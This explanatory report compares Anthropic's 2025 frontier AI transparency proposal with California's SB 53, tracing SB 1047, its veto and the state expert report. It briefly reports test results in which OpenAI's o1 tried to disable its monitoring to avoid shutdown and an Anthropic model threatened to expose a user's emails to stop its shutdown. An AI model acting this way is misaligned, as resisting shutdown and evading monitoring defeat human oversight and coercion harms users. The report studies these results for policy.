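# Anthropic's 2025 frontier AI transparency proposal and California's SB 53 compared

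## California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, proposed rules that would require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks. On 29 September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which put similar duties into state law. Anthropic is one of the few companies the law regulates, and it endorsed the bill before the Legislature passed it, so comparing the two texts can show how much of a regulated company's proposal the state enacted.

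Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 both came after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that the Legislature passed in 2024. The arguments over SB 1047 explain much about SB 53's design.

### Frontier models and the rules companies wrote for themselves

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, such a model could help cure a disease or design the next pandemic.

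Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and SB 53 later kept the figure. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that it matched the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. The smallest computing cluster that SB 1047 would have regulated, one that performs 10^20 operations per second, would take about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

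Counting operations is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the count doesn't directly measure what the finished model can do.

No US statute governed how developers handled the gravest risks of these models, so the leading companies made their own rules. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and commits the company to stricter safeguards as its models reach higher levels. In a letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) listed comparable documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic, and said that under all of them the developer tests each new generation of models for the capability to cause catastrophic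 harm and tightens its safety and security measures when a model crosses a threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies.

Developers also began routinely publishing system cards with new models. A system card reports how the developer tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Unlike a scaling policy, which sets out a company's ongoing commitments, a system card describes a single model.

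All of this was voluntary. Some developers had no policy, and others were vague about theirs. In a second letter, sent to Newsom in August 2024, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could check whether it was following its policy.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, set out to turn AI companies' safety promises into legal duties. His bill passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model, meaning it continued the model's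 training on new data, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable gravity.

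Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant halting the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had obtained and ran themselves. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether the company was following it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the full one.

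SB 1047 went beyond the voluntary policies by setting a standard for the result. A company's protocol had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state did not dictate the tests, but a court could decide whether a company's protocol was good enough, as well as whether the company had one.

The bill also required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything other than training, evaluation or compliance with the law.

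The bill would also have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill would also have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the state.

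SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. Starting in 2027, the agency would have updated the bill's computing thresholds each year with the board's approval, but it could not have changed the $100 million floor on training cost.

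If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that had only just crossed the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. For a breach that caused no such harm or threat, like a missing protocol, the Attorney General's main tool was a court order.

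### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic sent its first letter on 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but it accepted the premise that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply them.

Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had happened. That month's version of the bill would have let the state sue for large penalties if a company's protocol fell short of the required standard. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the right standard was. Its own leaders had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still turned up many ambiguities. The company said officials writing rules that early might be wrong about what works and could lock the industry into poor practices.

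Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have to publish a safety protocol, but they could decide its contents. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a protocol was missing, a developer made false statements about it, or a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a defective protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if a third party had misused the model. Anthropic conceded that nobody blames a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, but argued that a developer can train an AI system to refuse. However, liability applies only after a disaster, and some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. The exception for imminent risks only partly addresses this problem.

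The Legislature took some of the advice:

| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Much narrower enforcement before harm | Tied the large penalties to harm or imminent threat, but let the Attorney General seek court orders over any breach |
| Weigh the quality of a protocol when judging reasonable care | Did so |
| Scrap the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Scrapped it, but gave some powers to the Government Operations Agency and created the board |
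| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing and models | Removed them |
| Remove identity checks on buyers of computing | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept 72 hours |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept them in |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom in the second letter, dated 21 August, that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He did not ask the governor to sign, though his letter was more favourable to the bill than anything from Anthropic's main competitors. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with their concerns, and that OpenAI wanted regulation left to the federal government.

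In the August letter, Anthropic also set out what it thought any law on frontier AI should contain. It put transparency about safety practices first but did not think that was enough. Companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so Anthropic wanted the law to add stronger incentives, perhaps through liability or insurance. It also wanted the law to impose no burden beyond what was needed to prevent catastrophe. Amodei thought more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices had settled, possibly within two or three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

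Anthropic was more critical of the bill a year later, when it endorsed SB 53 and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" the earlier effort. That description fits the July 2024 draft better than the bill that reached the governor, which left the content of the protocol largely to the developer but still mandated a shutdown capability and a yearly audit.

### The veto

Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense industry lobbying campaign against SB 1047. Supporters thought the industry's complaints were overblown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its analysis of the bill that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

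Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His first objection was to one of its selling points, that it covered only the most expensive models. Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and to keep pace with them.

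Newsom's reasons partly conflict. His concern about small models supports a broader law, while his concern about basic functions supports a lighter one. The concern about small models also counts against any law that relies on a computing threshold, including the one he signed a year later. His point about adaptability was only partly fair. The bill provided for yearly updates to the computing thresholds, but its fixed cost floor would have excluded dangerous models that were cheap, however the technology changed.

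In his veto message, Governor Newsom still endorsed mandatory safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and acknowledged that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. After the veto, he convened a group of academic experts, who published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025.

### A smaller bill, and a threat from Congress

Wiener tried again on 7 January 2025 with SB 53, initially a placeholder. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was one sentence declaring an intent to legislate on safeguards for frontier models and on the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the expert group's findings. In KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*, Wiener said he could not wait until summer for the experts but might later include some or all of their recommendations. He also said he still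 had Anthropic's support; the company declined to comment.

SB 53 gained its first substantive provisions through Wiener's amendments of 27 February (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The amendments had two parts, both with forerunners in SB 1047. One established a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained the need with a Washington Post comparison between Meta, which was aiming to buy 350,000 of the specialised chips that AI work requires, and Stanford's language-processing group, which had 68.

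The other part protected whistleblowers. The version archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) defined a developer as anyone who had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing. Developers could not silence or punish employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They also had to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to anyone who made one. The committee argued that regulators lack the expertise to see inside these companies, so employees are often the only people in a position to notice a danger.

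This version of SB 53 did not require companies to write or publish a safety plan, and it did not mandate audits or limit releases. It left out the parts of SB 1047 that had drawn criticism, and it passed the Senate 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025.

By then Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives had just passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the bill included a clause that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years. California could not have enforced a statute like SB 53 until 2035. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules was slowing American firms in their competition with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ted Cruz, the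 chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times in June. Quartz quoted him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology, since it would prevent states from acting when there was no national policy to fall back on. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead.

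*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) recounts how the Senate weakened and then removed the clause. Senators first made it a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Cruz then offered a five-year version that exempted laws on matters such as child safety, but his Republican negotiating partner, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, withdrew her support and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision. Most Republican governors had also opposed it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic published its proposed transparency standard six days later.

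## The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, March to June 2025

On 17 June 2025, while senators argued over the moratorium, the experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic published its proposal three weeks later. The report had no legal force, but Wiener had said he might write some of its recommendations into SB 53, and legislators later cited it in the enacted law's findings (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

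### The group and its task

Newsom asked three people to lead the work in September 2024: Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the AI project ImageNet; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. All 23 authors contributed as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

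Newsom wanted help with governing generative AI, including guardrails against material risks. A press release from Newsom's office, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), described the group's task as an empirical analysis of where frontier models were heading, as he had requested in his veto message. The group took the request to be mainly about frontier models and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

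In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft report, collect feedback and finish by summer 2025. The draft came out on 18 March 2025. The group took comments until 8 April and received more than 60 submissions, mostly from academics, businesses and nonprofits.

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's press release for the final version, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), presented the report as California's answer to the moratorium. The group was less combative. It wanted states to align their rules with one another and leave room for federal law that protected consumers to a comparable degree.

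### Evidence from tobacco, oil and the internet

The group faced what an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may make rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Bommasani and colleagues responded by widening what counts as evidence. They argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. So in addition to harms already observed, they used historical cases, simulations and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to provoke a system into misbehaving.

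The tobacco case starts in the 1950s, when several studies linked smoking to lung cancer and the companies' own research confirmed the danger. The companies then funded research bodies that would call for more studies, to make the science look unsettled. They also lobbied for a weak warning label, and the one required from 1966 said only that the product "may be hazardous". Lawsuits revealed much of what the companies knew and led to a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

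The energy case is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

Outside scientists had reached much the same findings as the tobacco and oil companies, so missing evidence was only part of the problem. The group concluded that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because companies can cast doubt on evidence that is already public, and that someone independent has to check their claims. It called this approach "trust but verify". It also said it was not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, many of which already publish safety frameworks.

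The group's history of the internet is weaker. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines in a day, which the group attributed to a failure to build in security early. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) objected that there had been no such opportunity. The group's main early source was a 1976 article on computer crime, which predates the internet protocol and attributes the problem to operating systems. Nobody at that time could have planned security for a global public network. The review also mocked the statement that researchers had identified the worm's vulnerabilities "decades earlier", a phrase that is still in the final text. This is a good objection to the history and to any rule that depends on predicting a technology's future. It weakens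 the group's recommendations less, because regulators can collect disclosures and incident reports without predicting which harms will occur.

The adversarial tests gave more direct evidence about AI. In one, OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that its developers would shut it down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 per cent of trials. The group thought such results posed little immediate risk. But a model that behaves this way could cause trouble inside the company before release, so the group also wanted some transparency at that stage.

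### The test of marginal risk

The group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. A model that explains how to make a poison adds almost no risk if anyone could find the same instructions online in ten minutes, but it may add a lot if it also helps novices past the steps where they usually fail.

The group sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, sexual imagery made without consent, bias and privacy violations had already caused well-documented harm. For AI-enabled biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of control over AI systems, the evidence was growing but still unclear, and experts disagreed about whether such harms were months or decades away. SB 1047 had addressed this second group of risks, and SB 53 would too.

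Between March and June the group added several paragraphs of new evidence on these risks. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. That figure measures the model's knowledge, not how much further a novice would get with it than with a search engine. OpenAI addressed novices more directly when it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping them create known biological threats, though this was a company's forecast about its own products.

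### Disclosure of risks and safeguards

Bommasani and colleagues wanted more public information about where developers get their training data, how they manage risks, how they protect model weights from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. They relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of 14 developers that Bommasani had helped produce. In 2024 the developers averaged 47 per cent for disclosing risks, 31 per cent for disclosing safeguards and 15 per cent for disclosing their models' effects on the world.

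The group preferred public disclosure over disclosure only to officials, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm. It thought public disclosure would also help governments, which buy and regulate AI systems but have few enforcement staff.

The group answered the usual objection that transparency compromises other interests, such as security or trade secrets, by arguing that the industry is too immature to face such trade-offs yet. A company can describe a risk in general terms without explaining how to exploit it. It can publish what its competitors already know and give more sensitive material to the government in confidence. Much of the information already exists in internal documents, so publishing it should take little extra work.

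The index also contains some evidence for leaving disclosure voluntary. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, noted in its comment *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that the average overall score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when most disclosure was voluntary. But CDT doubted the gains would last. It pointed out that Google had begun releasing models faster than the safety reports it had promised, and expected competition to make such lapses more common.

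### Outside testing and protection for researchers

Developers can disclose only what they know, and the group thought they knew too little. It saw three advantages in testing by people with no contract with the developer. Thousands are willing to do it, far more than any company employs. They come from a wider range of backgrounds and disciplines, so they notice different problems. They also have no commercial interest in a favorable result.

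Most major models are available to the public in some form, but researchers faced legal obstacles to testing them. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and a researcher who exposes a flaw may lose access or be sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection like the one that independent cybersecurity testers have. The group endorsed the idea. It also wanted a system for sharing findings, because one model's flaw often affects others. For example, a prompt that defeats one language model's safeguards can often defeat those of its rivals.

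The group expected verified disclosure to help careful companies by making them look better than careless ones and lowering their exposure to lawsuits. This benefit depends on outside testers whose results people trust, and commenters told the group that the field still lacked agreed standards.

### Whistleblowers

Most of what outsiders learn about a developer is information it chose or had to release, but employees can reveal more. The group found that existing whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of law, which leaves a gap because few laws cover AI development. A company might endanger the public by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, yet break no law. So the group suggested protecting a broader range of good-faith reports.

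The report left open whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors as well as employees. Wider coverage would reveal more problems, but companies would need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. The report also called for clear reporting procedures, so that an employee could report a concern without disclosing trade secrets or dangerous technical details.

### Incident reports

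Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a government-run system for reporting AI incidents, modeled on those in medicine and aviation. Regulators in those fields collect reports of bad reactions to vaccines and of aircraft incidents, and look for patterns that no single hospital or airline could see. The main advantage of such a system for AI is that officials don't have to list every possible danger in advance. They define an incident by its result, such as injury or financial loss, and learn about the causes from the reports.

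The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for the people and companies that use their models. Developers have information that others lack, but users see failures that developers never hear about. The report also suggested excusing developers from some mandatory reporting if they had tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would reward early testing, but it could also excuse companies whose tests had missed something, and the report did not explain how to avoid that.

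The group recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones, and widening it as officials learn more. It said agencies with the relevant expertise should see the reports and, where possible, act under powers they already have. The group admitted that incident reporting systems often fall short. Even where the law requires reports, as with some adverse drug reactions, compliance can be low, and reading the reports takes money and staff. The federal government's planned system for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the group expected the benefits to be far larger.

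### Thresholds and the case for computing as a first filter

The group compared four kinds of threshold for deciding who must comply with such duties: the size of the company, the resources that went into the model, what the model can do in tests, and how widely people use it. It advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. Thresholds based on employees or revenue might suit a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results might suit one meant to stop the misuse of dangerous capabilities.

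Practical matters can override this. A developer can learn a model's test results only after training it, and the model's influence only after release, so a threshold based on either cannot impose duties on the developer's earlier work. Outsiders must also be able to check the figure a threshold uses, or companies may decide that the law does not apply to them.

Compute does well on these practical points. Developers can estimate it early, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and data centre operators can help verify it. But it is a poor measure of danger. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model do more computation when it answers a question, and the training total does not properly account for either technique. The total also does not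 measure how many people will use the model.

The group concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone to decide which developers bear which duties. If they use it at all, it works best as an inexpensive first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Duties would then depend on something else, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The group considered those tests promising but not ready, because nobody had settled which ones to trust.

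A filter of this kind misses dangerous small models because they never reach the second stage. Newsom had made the same complaint about SB 1047. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act as a partial remedy. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but it lets the regulator consider other measures, and a scientific panel can flag models below that threshold. The group wanted California to be able to change both the metric and the threshold.

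The report also cautioned against general measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, while a huge firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 later used a revenue test, but only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties.

### What the group left open

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular law. They proposed no penalty for developers that published nothing or published false information. They also set no numerical threshold and did not say which agency should collect incident reports. In discussing whistleblowers, they chose not to address enforcement or the effect of non-disclosure agreements, though they called both essential.

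This restraint made the draft easy to praise. CalMatters, a California news site, reported that a computer industry trade group approved of it, as did Wiener, who was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that its main advice to the state was to wait and see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a supporter of SB 1047, called it progress but wanted specific proposals. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reported that safety advocates were divided, with some wanting tougher compliance rules. The final version was no more specific on these points, so it could support a strict law or a mild one.

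### What public comment changed

The group summarised the comments without naming who made them, so revisions can rarely be traced to one commenter. The clearest match between a comment and a revision concerns free speech. CDT had warned that a law forcing companies to publish information might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. The draft had not dealt with this, but the final report advises lawmakers to ask for information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome to provide, because courts are more likely to uphold such requirements. Under this advice, a law would do better to ask a company which tests it ran than to ask for its opinion on how dangerous its model is.

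CDT was less successful in asking the group to encourage developers to let qualified outsiders test models before release. The final report recommends that developers disclose how much early access outside testers had, but not that they grant any.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) asked the working group to warn more strongly that any law without a way to update its thresholds would soon miss its target. They cited SB 1047 as a bill that lacked one, which was unfair because its final text let a state agency revise the computing thresholds. The group strengthened its passages on updating thresholds and on the limits of compute. Some other commenters had defended compute thresholds, while others had wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly.

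The institute's comment on whistleblowers had little effect. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the working group's example of an employee who reports a breach of company policy. If the law protected only reports of that kind, a company could reduce its exposure by adopting a weaker policy. They suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that there is a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, as federal law does for government employees. The group kept its example and did not address their point that California's Labor Code already protects employees who report violations of law, so a new statute would add something only if it went further. It did expand its discussion of people who are not employees.

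The group made two smaller revisions to prevent misreadings. It clarified that its safe harbour was for outside researchers, not AI companies, and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of an incident.

### Anthropic's response to the draft

Anthropic responded the week the draft appeared, less than four months before publishing its own proposal. It welcomed the emphasis on transparency and singled out the passages on how developers protect their models from theft and test them for national security risks. It said it already followed many of the recommendations by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, reporting test results with each major model and using outside testers.

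Anthropic then said that frontier companies were not required to have a safety and security policy, "even one entirely of their choice", to describe it publicly, or to document their tests, and so not all of them did. It thought governments could improve this in a "light-touch" way that would not impede innovation. It also predicted that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026.

Anthropic's March statement asked for less than its August 2024 letter to Newsom, which had also suggested liability or insurance. The March statement does not mention liability, insurance, whistleblowers, incident reports or thresholds, and it mentions outside testing only as something Anthropic already did.

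## Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025

Anthropic's March statement had called for light-touch transparency rules without saying what they should contain. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which Anthropic posted on its website on 7 July, fills in some of the detail. It lists six tenets for rules that could apply at state, federal or international level. The post links to Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline in numbered points that is closer to what a legislator's staff would need.

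Neither text is a draft bill or mentions California. Anthropic presented its proposal as an interim step because it expected industry, governments and academics to need months or years to agree on safety standards and reliable ways of testing models.

### The six tenets

Anthropic wanted the law to apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It had not settled on figures, but its staff had discussed thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. In the post, Anthropic invited start-ups to comment on where to set the thresholds.

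Each developer above the threshold would have to write what Anthropic called a secure development framework, a document on how the company assesses and reduces unreasonable risks from its models. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from "misaligned model autonomy", which means a model acting on its own against the wishes of its developers and users. Anthropic compared the document to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to similar ones from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

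The developer would then publish the framework on its website, with sensitive passages removed, and certify that it was complying with the framework. It would also publish a system card with each new model and update the card if it substantially revised the model.

Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its framework, so that an employee who exposed the lie could rely on existing whistleblower protections. This would partly close the gap in whistleblower law that the California report had found. Anthropic also favored the ban because it would focus enforcement on "purposeful misconduct" rather than honest mistakes.

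The remaining tenet, a principle rather than a duty, is that standards should start out light and change as experts come to agree on best practice. Anthropic also wanted periodic reviews of the thresholds but didn't say who should carry them out.

### The framework document

The outline has four parts, on scope, duties before a model's release, publication and enforcement. The post requires developers to have a secure development framework, and the outline's most important addition is that they must "develop and follow" one. Without the duty to follow it, a company could ignore its framework and publicly admit doing so without violating the ban on lying.

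Anthropic set seven minimum standards. The first five concern what a framework contains, and the last two are things the company must do:

1. Identify the models that the framework applies to.
2. Describe how the company plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including its standards, its tests of what models can do, and its safeguards.
3. Address the process for changing the framework.
4. Name the corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance.
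5. Describe how employees can raise concerns about the framework, and how the company protects them from retaliation.
6. Confirm separately, before deploying a frontier model, that the company has put the framework into practice.
7. Keep copies of the framework and its updates for at least five years.

None of these requirements sets a level of safety. Under the proposal, a company would have to describe its tests, but it would decide which tests to run, which results count as dangerous and how to respond to them.

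For example, a developer's framework might promise to test whether each new model can help someone make nerve agents, and to add filters if it can. Before release, the developer would confirm that it had done this. At release, it would publish the method, the result and any filters in a system card, and certify its compliance on its website. If it had skipped the test and certified anyway, an attorney general could seek civil penalties.

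The developer would also have 30 days to correct a breach, known as a right to cure. Anthropic didn't explain what would count as curing a false certificate, such as running the check late or just withdrawing the claim, and it made no exception for deliberate lies. It also didn't specify whether breaching the framework without making a false statement would be among the "material violations" that carry penalties, though the duty to follow the framework suggests that it would.

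The post would let a company remove material from a system card if publishing it could compromise public safety or the model's security. The outline would also allow redactions for trade secrets and confidential business information, categories that a company could stretch to cover embarrassing test results. But unlike the post, the outline would require the company to identify and briefly justify each omission in the public version, so readers would know where something was missing.

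The newsletter *Last Week in AI Policy* called the whole proposal "very light on detail" but recognised that Anthropic had kept it that way on purpose (*Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument against stricter rules was that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would be counterproductive. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published nine months earlier, gives scores for SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. The best model listed solved 1.96 per cent of them in October 2023 and 49 per cent in October 2024. If a legislature had set a danger threshold of 20 per cent in 2023, it would have looked remote at the time, but ordinary commercial models would have passed it within a year.

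This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to avoid any standard at all. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care named no tests, and courts could have adapted it as knowledge improved. Anthropic's separate objection in 2024, that nobody yet knew the right standard, applies to courts as much as to legislators.

In October 2024, Anthropic argued from its own experience that writing a framework is useful even if the company chooses the contents. Several of its teams had needed to hire more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting the commitments in its published Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had also made staff turn abstract worries about catastrophe into specific scenarios that they could test. On this account, a framework changes a company's behaviour even before anyone outside reads it. That is plausible for a company that wrote its policy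 willingly, but the effect could be weaker if a company writes one only because the law requires it and leaves the job to its lawyers.

Anthropic's second argument was that disclosure was voluntary, so companies could stop as their models became more powerful. There was already some sign of this. The Deep View's *Fight to make frontier AI less secretive*, a newsletter article published that week, noted that OpenAI had loosened its own policy. The company would now consider releasing models it rated as high or even critical risk if competitors had already released comparable ones, and it had stopped testing for manipulation and mass disinformation before release.

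Later evidence suggests that this was part of a pattern. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Of the changes, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. When companies published explanations of their revisions, or published none, 64 per cent of the material changes went unmentioned or were only partly described. The share was 70 per cent for weakenings and 52 per cent for strengthenings. The 75 per cent figure is probably a little high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it moved in both directions at once. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Even so, the gap between weakening and strengthening is wide.

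Anthropic's proposal would have required large developers to keep publishing a framework, but would have let them weaken it. The framework only had to "address" how the company would change it, and the company would not have had to tell the public what had changed. It would have had to keep old versions for five years, which would help an investigator, but the outline didn't require it to leave them online. Anthropic's own practice goes further. According to Zhu, it has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI has published no account of any of its revisions.

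Anthropic's third argument was that published frameworks and system cards would give policymakers evidence to help them decide whether they needed stricter rules, since people disagreed about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. A test that Amodei described in a June New York Times essay shows what such evidence could look like. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down. Amodei compared tests like this to wind-tunnel trials of aircraft, which reveal defects before anyone flies.

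A legislator would learn something useful from reading about that test. But developers would choose and run the tests and write the summaries themselves. A careless developer that ran few tests would have few alarming results to report, so the evidence would be weakest for the companies that most needed regulating. By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought disclosure was enough, though its *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave the accelerating pace of AI as the reason, not anything that companies had disclosed.

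Anthropic also hoped that transparency would reward responsible developers by letting the public tell them apart from irresponsible ones. In its March statement, it had suggested that this could draw companies into "positive-sum competitions", in which each tries to look safer than its rivals.

### What the proposal leaves out

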